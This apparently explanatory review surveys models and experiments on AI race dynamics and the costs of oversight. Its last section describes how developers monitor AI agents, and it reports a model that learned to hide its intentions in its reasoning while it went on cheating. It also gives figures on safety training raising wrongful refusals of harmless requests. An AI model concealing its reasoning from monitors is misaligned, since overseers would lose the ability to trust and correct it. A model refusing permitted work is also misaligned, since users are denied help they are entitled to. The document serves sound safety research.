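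*D* is easy to convert to months. One unit of *D* is the advantage a team would gain by giving up all its precautions. If complete safety would delay a project by ten months, one unit is ten months, and a leader with *e* = 0.8 needs a lead of eight months to be completely safe. A two-month lead gets it a quarter of the way to complete safety. At *e* = 1 the runner-up takes no precautions, so the leader's precautions can delay it by no more than its lead. When *e* is below 1, the runner-up keeps some precautions, so the same lead allows the leader to take more.

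### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The second case could arise when a company can count its chips and researchers but doesn't know how hard the AI will be to build.

A team that knows nothing can work out the effect of cutting its safety by a small amount ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*. If there are *n* teams, it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so every team chooses

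*s* = µ/(*en*),

or 1 if that is larger than 1. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk.

The table shows the winning team's safety level, calculated from these formulas for two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
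| 1.8 and 1.7 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1.8 and 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average over all possible pairs | 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The chance of disaster is zero when teams don't know any team's capability, 33% when they know only their own and 42% when they know everyone's. Full information makes a lopsided race safe, because the leader can see that it has room for precautions, but it makes a close race very dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes risks only if it is weak. The other teams must then be weak too, which becomes rare as µ grows. With full information, the top two teams only need to be close in capability for the winner to take risks.

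In this model, disaster is never more likely when teams know nothing about capabilities than when they know only their own or every team's, but either of the last two cases can be the riskier one. With two teams and both *e* and µ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% if the teams know neither capability, 78% if each knows only its own and 67% if each knows both.

Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states compete, and a state whose score is *k* points higher than its rival's wins with odds of *e*^(*mk*) to 1, where *m* is the decisiveness of the race (and *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity). A score advantage of 0.2 gives a 73% chance of winning when *m* is 5 and a 98% chance when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the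 results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

When luck matters more, cutting corners achieves less, and states are more careful. This is particularly true of two states that know they are close in capability, since luck then removes much of their reason to compete for a small advantage. In one set of simulations with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was riskier than private knowledge when *m* was above about 6, and less risky below that. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that disclosure is safer early in a technology's development, when nobody is sure what will work, and that secrecy is safer near the end.

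Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the dangers of ignorance with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 of the missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows that the mechanism is possible, but it is weaker evidence that it is common, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked their examples to illustrate the model.

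Another of their results covers races in which the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's. This matters for AI because a company that comes second may still run a dangerous system. In such a race, each state gets less of the benefit of its own care. With enmity at 0.9 and no information about capabilities, safety is 45% lower than when only the winner's precautions count, unless the states are cautious enough to stay at complete safety.

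A larger lead doesn't always help, either. A 2022 draft of *International Races for Risky Technologies* examines how two states' relative positions affect the risks they take. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who summarize the line of work it belongs to, report that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A state that is far behind and dreads losing has little to gain from being careful.

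### Racing and pacing over time

Companies see some of what their rivals are doing and can speed up or slow down in response. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this continuously. Each picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. Safety knowledge rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level of capability that this knowledge can make safe. Above that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time, and its likelihood rises or stays the same as the firm's capability moves further past the safe level.

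A firm's profit grows by a proportion α for each unit of capability it adds and shrinks by a proportion β for each unit its rival adds, with α larger than β. If both race, profits grow at rate α − β. If both pace (advance at exactly the rate *g*), profits grow at *g*(α − β) and there is no risk.

To see when pacing pays, suppose that the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leading firm is above the safe level. An income that starts at 1, grows at rate *a* and is discounted at rate *r* is worth 1/(*r* − *a*), and a constant risk of losing it works like extra discounting. Starting from a tie at the safe level, each firm's profits are worth

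pacing together: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))  racing together: 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

With *r* = 0.15, α − β = 0.10 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.05. Pacing is worth 1/0.10 = 10. Racing is worth 14.3 at a hazard of 0.02, 10 at 0.05, and 7.7 at 0.08. If the time unit is a year, two firms facing a hazard of 0.04 would rather race, even with a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years. They count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they also cared about everyone else's losses.

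When the hazard rises with distance above the safe level, the model replaces λ with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. The model then has three regimes. The last column adds α = 0.20 and β = 0.10 to the example.

| Effective hazard | What firms can settle into | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing from a tie at the safe level | Below 0.05 |
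| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not racing at all times | Above 0.10 |

(These are equilibria in which each firm looks only at the current state of the race and not at how it got there.)

Above the higher cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. For each unit of time at pace *g*, the leader gives up 1 − *g* units of capability, which costs it a proportion (1 − *g*)α of its profits, but it avoids a hazard of λ. The other cutoff is lower because, if the rival slows down too, each firm also avoids losing the (1 − *g*)β that its rival's progress would have cost it.

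Only the more capable firm can reduce the danger in this way, because the danger depends on the more capable of the two. If the firms are tied and one slows while the other races, the danger is just as great as before.

Under pacing, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. A leader at the safe level moves forward at rate *g* and lets the follower close the gap, after which both continue at that rate. A leader somewhat above the safe level pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up, though it may find it worthwhile to race a little further first. A leader too far above the safe level never stops, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. A pacing agreement that two companies would keep today might therefore not hold once both are well past what they know how to make safe.

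The leader therefore uses up its whole lead, which makes sense only if the rival then paces too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's worked examples, from the middle regime, a leader that slows down and then faces a rival that keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it makes racing the better reply to a rival that always races. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone.

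Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race. Both pace as long as both always have, but if either stops pacing, both race forever. When the hazard is below the higher cutoff, this threat is credible, and it can sustain pacing if and only if pacing together is worth at least as much to them as racing together.

Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less by matching it. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the lower cutoff falls from 0.05 to 0.02. But when the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the safe level, racing remains a possible outcome no matter how close *g* comes to the firms' top speed.

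### Hidden progress

The model so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. To reflect companies' private use of new models, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between developing a model and deploying it, and rivals learn of the model only when it is deployed. A firm can now abandon the slower pace and race unnoticed for *L* units of time. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has gained a permanent extra lead of *L*(1 − *g*).

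With a constant hazard, their formula for the value of cheating becomes

*B*(*L*) = 1/*a* − *e*^(−*aL*)(1/*a* − 1/*b*),

where *a* = *r* + λ − α + β*g*, *b* = *r* + λ − α + β, and *e* is again the mathematical constant. In the example, with λ at 0.06, *a* is 0.06 and *b* is 0.11. Cheating is worth 9.1 if the rival notices immediately, 9.5 with a lag of one year, 9.9 with two years and 10.3 with three. Pacing is worth 10, so it can last only if the lag is shorter than about 2.1 years. At a hazard of 0.055, which is nearer the cutoff, the longest tolerable lag is about one year.

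Those lags are longer than the weeks or months for which companies keep models private, but the rates in the example are slow for the AI industry. If every rate were ten times as high, the longest tolerable lag at the equivalent of λ = 0.06 would fall to about two and a half months. Faster disclosure matters in the middle regime, between the two cutoffs, where firms could pace but might not. Outside that regime the lag makes no difference, because pacing holds above the higher cutoff and fails below the lower one whatever the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor such as METR that can see internal progress, could shorten the lag.

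This conclusion is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the two models concern different information, which arrives at different times. In the 2013 model, teams learn how capable everyone is and then make a single choice that no rival can respond to. A leader can use what it learns only to work out how much safety it can maintain and still win, which is very little if a rival is close behind. In the 2026 model, firms watch one another's progress as it happens and can respond to it, so the prospect of being noticed stops them from sprinting.

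Both effects could occur in the same industry. An announcement that two companies were only a month apart might frighten both into cutting tests, while regular checks that neither had exceeded an agreed pace might let both continue testing. An auditor might be able to confirm the pace without revealing the gap, although a company can already guess much of the gap from its rival's released models.

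Even information about a rival's conduct doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can't restart once they stop and that learn of a rival's stop only after a delay. A firm may then hold out, hoping that its rival will stop first and leave it ahead. Somewhat faster detection can make this free-riding more attractive. Very fast detection removes the temptation, because a firm that learns of its rival's stop within a day can gain only about a day's progress by holding out.

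The outcome also depends on trust, which in that paper means how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes one result: "With low trust, every equilibrium races to ruin." With intermediate trust, firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster strikes. A company that thinks its rival is reckless may therefore race even if both are sensible.

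### More rivals

Adding competitors shortens the typical lead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the average gap between the two most capable of *n* teams is µ/(*n* + 1). With public information and with µ and *e* both at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. Adding teams raises the risk except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, extra teams make it less likely that the winner is a weak team taking large risks.

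Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. They also find that above a critical number, firms continue to race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

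That can be rational because a disaster would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part. Suppose, for illustration, that every company would lose 300 in a disaster and that other companies' efforts carry a 30% chance of one. Staying out is then worth −90. If the company joins, the chance of disaster rises to 33%, but it has a one-in-four chance of winning a prize of 100 if there is no disaster. Joining is worth about −99 + 17 = −82. Dziuda gives the same explanation in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. This may be one reason some AI executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on the race.

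The number of firms also determines whether limiting their resources is wise. More resources always bring AGI sooner. They increase the risk when there are many firms, but when there are few, the firms use enough of the added resources for safety that the risk falls, so taking chips away from them could raise it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race among three labs, from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize. If all three labs are level and one gets a year ahead, its chance of winning rises from about 33% to 55%. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

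A lab in this model will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ how strongly early arrival affects the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of what is at stake for the industry. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 0.083. (The total hazard at full speed is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.) A common rule that set one pace for every lab would accept the same month for a reduction of only 0.0025. The prize would still go to one of them, so as a group the labs lose nothing by arriving later except through discounting.

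| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs under a common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The row with the 12-month limit is the most useful for thinking about leads because it roughly fits a group of companies a year ahead of everyone else. In the model, delaying together would cut the risk by more than a third, but the risk would remain very high.

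One lab acting alone can reduce the risk much less. If it slows to the pace that an unlimited common rule would set, its rivals cut the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement from binding all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to doing so. But in Gan's model the response depends on the size of the prize, and rivals may speed up instead if it is small compared with the rest of their business. Gan also expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but leaves each lab to set its own pace, to have little effect on speed.

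Publishing research has a different effect from disclosing who is ahead. If every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead. Each lab's work would also move the whole industry forward, so each would weigh the full danger it added. Gan shows that the labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication is slower and less complete, however. The model also leaves out the help that publication would give foreign rivals, which is a serious omission for a developer that needs a lead over them.

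The 18 months and the 75% in the table are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, and chose κ so that the model would reproduce those figures. The results for the common rule depend on these choices. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25% instead, a common rule still reduces it, to about 4%, but the gain is much smaller.

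The 69-month path is also extreme. Labs on it would put 0.06% of their computing power into capability research and rely on the growth of their data centers for progress. That would be close to a halt for several years. The path looks attractive partly because the labs' payoffs in the model exclude income from the AI services they sell along the way.

### What the answers depend on

The lead a developer needs depends heavily on how bad it thinks a disaster would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race toward superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of *C*, which can be far greater than 1. In the model, both states race when *C* is low, especially if neither is far ahead, and both pause when *C* is high enough. In between, both may prefer a joint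 pause but not trust each other to keep it, or the leader may pause while the other state races to overtake it.

Armstrong's formula can show how much this matters for a lead. Suppose that losing is worth 1 − *W* and catastrophe is worth −*C*. Rescaling the payoffs so that victory is again worth 1 and catastrophe 0 gives an enmity of

*e* = *W*/(1 + *C*).

If losing is worth nothing (*W* = 1) and a catastrophe is three times as bad as victory is good, *e* is 0.25. The leader then needs a lead of only 0.25 for complete safety, and a lead of 0.2, which earlier produced a 75% chance of disaster, now produces a 20% chance. Evidence that persuaded every developer that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought could therefore do as much good as several more months of lead. The runner-up is the most important one to persuade, because its willingness to cut corners limits how cautious the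 leader can be.

Fear of a shared disaster restrains a developer only if slowing down makes the disaster less likely. In Tan, *The Suicide Region*, the United States and China each want to act before the other, and the shared risk does not affect when they move because each would suffer the disaster whoever caused it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk does restrain the leader, because its own pause lowers the danger at once. The two models imply opposite choices for a company, and the right choice depends on whether its rivals could soon cause the same disaster without it. A lead of a few months over every rival makes the company more like Fudenberg and Koh's leader, but only until the rivals catch up.

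Delay is also worthwhile only if it makes later systems safer. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety knowledge grows at a steady rate whatever the firms do. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts later hazards by nearly two-thirds. If that research produced nothing, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would do it. Labs can also offset some of the benefit of better safety by going faster. If every lab in Gan's model puts 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the labs race harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall to 4% if a common rule also governed their speed.

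All these results also assume that developers calculate their best response and act on it. A board that is afraid of losing may depart from its best response, either by cutting corners or by holding back. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they face such a choice.

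## Experiments in which people play out a race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies, and paired them online. Each player ran a company in a technology race against the other. In every round, each player simultaneously chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk.

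The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had taken more steps by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid a few points, and Unsafe paid more than Safe whatever the rival chose. If the rival chose Safe, Unsafe paid 2.4 points and Safe paid 1. If the rival chose Unsafe, Unsafe paid 2 points and Safe paid 0.6.

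Choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Under the 60% cap, someone who won after choosing Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of losing everything. Only winners and tied players faced this risk, so a player who chose Unsafe and lost the race kept the round payments.

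Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, nine from the rounds and 50 from the split prize. The table shows what they could expect if they always chose Unsafe, and how people played.

| Cap on the risk | Expected points each if both always choose Unsafe | Average share of Unsafe choices after round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 6.8 | 56.4% |

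At the 10% cap, a pair did slightly better by racing, so those players faced almost no conflict between speed and safety. At the 90% cap, people still chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though a pair that always raced could expect to lose nearly everything. The prize probably explains much of this, because even the smallest lead won all 100 points. In a nine-round race at the 90% cap against a rival who always chose Safe, choosing Unsafe once would raise a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

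### Two failed predictions

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their two main hypotheses before collecting any data. They expected people to choose Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. But players behaved almost identically under the two caps (*p* = 1 after correction for multiple comparisons), and their choice of gamble did not significantly predict their Unsafe choices (*p* = 0.15).

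The players' lack of response to the cap contrasts sharply with theory. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the main setting, this model predicts 98% Unsafe under the 60% cap and 1.9% under the 90% cap. The model comes close to the real players' behavior only if earnings have 200 times less influence on which strategies spread and the simulated players experiment more.

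Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the early results. Its players chose Unsafe more often than players in the other two groups (corrected *p* = 0.027 and 0.016). But the groups played in different months and differed in makeup. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In the regressions that control for nationality, age and sex, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

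### How players responded to each other

After the registered tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made after the first round. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each circumstance changes the odds of an Unsafe choice. A positive coefficient means an Unsafe choice becomes more likely.

| Circumstance | Full model | Same model without the player's first-round choice | Model that gives each pair its own baseline |
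|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) | 0.640 (*p* = 0.001) | 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) |
| Player is one step further ahead | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) | −0.286 (*p* = 0.064) |

(The first row applies to players who had just chosen Safe themselves, and the second to cases where both players had.)

A coefficient of 0.607 means that a rival's Unsafe move multiplies a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8, which would raise an even chance to 65%. In the last column's model, the chance rises only to 57%. That model allows for some pairs containing two bold players, whose choices would match even if neither was reacting to the other. It may overcorrect, though, because a pair can also become bold when its members copy each other early on.

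The evidence on being ahead is weaker. In the full model, extending a lead by one step lowers a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 43%, but only if both players had just chosen Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the coefficients sum to +0.17, so a bigger lead goes with slightly more risk-taking. A simpler model that doesn't separate these cases also has a small positive coefficient (0.106), but it is not statistically significant. The paper's title therefore overstates the results in claiming that falling behind drives unsafe development.

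These results are exploratory because the researchers chose the analyses after seeing the data. Anyone who tries several reasonable models has a good chance of finding a *p*-value just below 0.05, so the 0.048 for being ahead is little more than a reason to run another experiment. The response to a rival's move is more trustworthy because it has the same sign in every model, and people in other repeated games also tend to copy their partners. Pham and colleagues reran the full model on the same data and reproduced its main coefficients to within 0.002, which makes a calculation error unlikely but doesn't show whether the pattern would hold for new players.

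### What the design leaves out

Every player competed with a rival for the same prize, so the study does not measure the effect of competition. Choosing Unsafe also paid more in each round, and people might have chosen it just as often without a rival. To test this, researchers would need a second group whose members won the prize without having to beat anyone.

In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could ruin every developer and many people outside the industry. Shared harm could make players more or less careful, depending on whether they think their own restraint would prevent it, and the experiment can't show which effect it would have.

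The researchers also did not assign anyone a lead. Players got ahead mostly by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders included many people who were already inclined to take risks. Winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start. If a player started two steps ahead and kept choosing Safe, a rival who always chose Unsafe would take four rounds to catch up. Researchers could then see whether people used a lead to be careful, and how much of it they were willing to give up.

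### Language models as players

Using AI models in place of people would let researchers run thousands of such races cheaply. Pham and colleagues tested this substitution by having seven models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the models' average share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 averaged 33%, but it responded to the risk much more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time under the lowest cap and almost never under the highest.

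When the researchers changed the prompt's description of a company's executive from the most cautious version to the boldest, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher could therefore largely determine what such an experiment finds about AI developers by choosing how to describe them.

Pham and colleagues also checked whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. This check didn't cover the stronger models, which may do much better. The comparison is a reasonable test of whether language models can stand in for human players, and so far they can't. It doesn't estimate how a real company would behave.

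### Strategy games with expert players

In role-played strategy games, players have many more options than Safe and Unsafe. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, analyzed 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually played the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Many of the players already knew about AI safety concerns. In each turn, the teams divided their research effort among projects and chose policies, which could include treaties, spying and military action. A team that built AI powerful enough to transform the world then rolled dice to determine whether it was safe.

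No team ever delayed deploying such a system because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. Companies often spent much of the game persuading governments that safety was important, then neglected it until the end or tried to get others to pay for it.

In a few games, the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply. How easily a team could cheat depended on how much work the teams had put into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research resources broke the agreement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think nationalizing the companies, especially alongside an international agreement, gave players the best chance of a safe outcome, but even then deception could undo the agreement.

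A lead was also less secure in these games than in the mathematical models. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked a leader that seemed about to finish, often with a cyberattack. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for chips led the Chinese side to seize Taiwan's chip factories, which set the US companies back. Even a leader that wanted to follow a safety plan would have had trouble in these games if the plan required six undisturbed months in the lead.

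The companies also almost always raced to advance their technology as quickly as possible when teams made all their research public. In Gan's model, immediate publication slows the labs down because none of them can get ahead. The players may have reacted differently because they could still compete for researchers and resources, and because they had to do something with their turn.

Some of this behavior probably comes from the rules. A team on the last turn has little to gain by waiting, because the game will end before anyone uses the extra time to make the system safer. A real company continues to operate after delaying a model. Each turn also covers two years, which is far too long to represent the leads that real companies have. A developer six months ahead may finish in the same turn as its rival, and in many games several teams did reach the final technology together.

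The number 43 makes the evidence look more precise than it is. The evidence comes from a structured discussion with three senior facilitators about what they remembered, and most of the patterns have no exact count. The designers also created the game partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI. The finding that no team delayed is harder to misremember than the others, because the facilitators themselves put the question to the players.

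More recent exercises focus on governments. The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI at RAND, a US research organization, has run hundreds of simulations with policymakers, industry leaders and academics. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours responding to a crisis, sometimes playing the president's senior security advisers.

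In one scenario, as Girven describes it, China announces a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within twelve months, while a US company says it has already achieved AGI and asks Washington for help. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in a report whose main title is also *Infinite Potential*, found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The belief that the lead was short therefore threatened oversight by the state as well as within a company.

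### From players to companies

The two kinds of game have almost opposite weaknesses as evidence about real developers. In the laboratory game, researchers recorded every choice and paid players according to the results, so they could estimate how often a player followed a rival into taking risks. But the players were members of the public competing for £2, and they couldn't talk to each other, make a deal or ask a government to intervene. Company executives can do all of these things, and they must also consider investors, employees and courts.

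The strategy games include many of those options and attract players who understand the subject. They can reveal moves that a simple model omits, such as an attack on the leader, but they are poor evidence of how likely any move is, because the players face no real consequences and the facilitator strongly influences what happens. Smith and colleagues use games mainly to find out what information and plans a government would need in a crisis, which is a more modest aim than predicting what it would do.

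Real companies have already departed somewhat from the pattern in *Intelligence Rising*. Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks for safety reasons, even though strong rivals were close behind. That decision was much easier than the one the players faced, because Anthropic was postponing the training of one more model, while the players had a finished system that they believed would decide the race.

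## Measurements of what oversight costs

Researchers and developers have measured many of the burdens of oversight whose size had to be assumed in the models and games. Training an AI model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at other work. Something also has to check the model whenever it runs, and holding it back for tests delays its release. Most of the figures from companies describe safeguards they chose to adopt. Companies rarely adopt a safeguard that would ruin them, so these figures probably understate the burden of oversight in general.

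### Training

Image-recognition researchers saw this trade-off before chatbots, when they found that networks trained to resist deliberately misleading pictures became less accurate. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of an "alignment tax" in language models to Askell and colleagues in 2021. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues later found losses in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering in models trained on human feedback.

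Some of the largest losses come from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. In one version, each response was a stock line of reasoning followed by a refusal. In the other, which used a dataset called SafeChain, each response gave long reasoning before the answer. The researchers then tested the model on mathematics, science and 1,000 new harmful questions.

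| Stage | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Or trained on SafeChain instead | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's ability below its level before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered scores by 7 points and eliminated half of the harmful answers. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so the sacrifice was almost entirely in ability rather than compute. With another 32B model, SafeChain lowered the score on a science test by only one point, but it also reduced harmful answers less, from 51% to 42%.

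Huang and colleagues thought the trade-off looked unavoidable for a developer that trains reasoning first and safety afterwards. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained both together and corrected the safety updates where the two conflicted. Training changes a model's internal numbers a little at a time. Let *s* be the direction in which the safety examples push those numbers and *r* the direction in which the reasoning examples push them. If *s* and *r* partly oppose each other, so that their product *s*·*r* is negative, the method replaces *s* with

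*s* − (*s*·*r* / |*r*|²) *r*,

which removes the part of *s* that works against *r* and leaves the rest. In a toy model with two numbers, where *s* is (3, −2) and *r* is (0, 1), the corrected push is (3, 0). Sun and colleagues prove that for small enough steps the corrected update does no harm to performance on the reasoning examples. That doesn't guarantee anything about tasks those examples don't resemble.

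The results are much better than those of 2025. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score across mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell only from 65.5 to 64.8, but its score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7, a large drop for a method meant to eliminate the tax. A 14-billion-parameter model's average improved slightly, and the largest model, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge.

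Wrongful refusals account for most of the remaining downside. The original model refused 4.7% of a set of harmless requests chosen partly because they resemble harmful ones. Safety training raised this to 47.7%, and extra training on harmless examples lowered it to 22.3%. Ordinary users send far fewer borderline requests, so they would see far fewer refusals, but a customer who works in medicine or computer security might see them daily.

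The size of the training tax therefore depends heavily on the method. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate safety, likewise finds no good reason to assume that lost usefulness is inevitable. Some methods may take little extra work and barely reduce a model's abilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic data to a model's initial training data, which had only a marginal effect on general capabilities and needed no new algorithm. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to add and sacrifices little ability, so widely used techniques should tend to have a small training tax.

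### Running

An output classifier is a separate model that screens conversations and blocks dangerous ones, such as those that could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic's first published version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer users. It also led to about 19 more refusals in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points.

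The next version added only about 1% to the compute, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A detector that uses very little compute reads the model's internal activity in every exchange and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. If the detector adds 0.3% to the compute for every exchange, and the stronger classifier adds 24% but runs on only 3% of exchanges, the total is 0.3% + 0.03 × 24%, or about 1%. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

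These classifiers mainly guard against dangerous users. Watching an AI agent for its own misconduct takes more work, because a harmful plan may extend over hours of apparently normal steps. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's internal monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors, which is the compute models use as they work. OpenAI's system also starts with detectors that use little compute, but it passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work.

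Monitoring is much more effective when the overseer can read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax", in two senses, for what a developer gives up to keep that reasoning readable. *CoT Monitoring* found that heavily penalizing a model for bad thoughts in its reasoning taught it to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat. In that paper, the tax is the improvement a developer gives up by not training directly on the reasoning.

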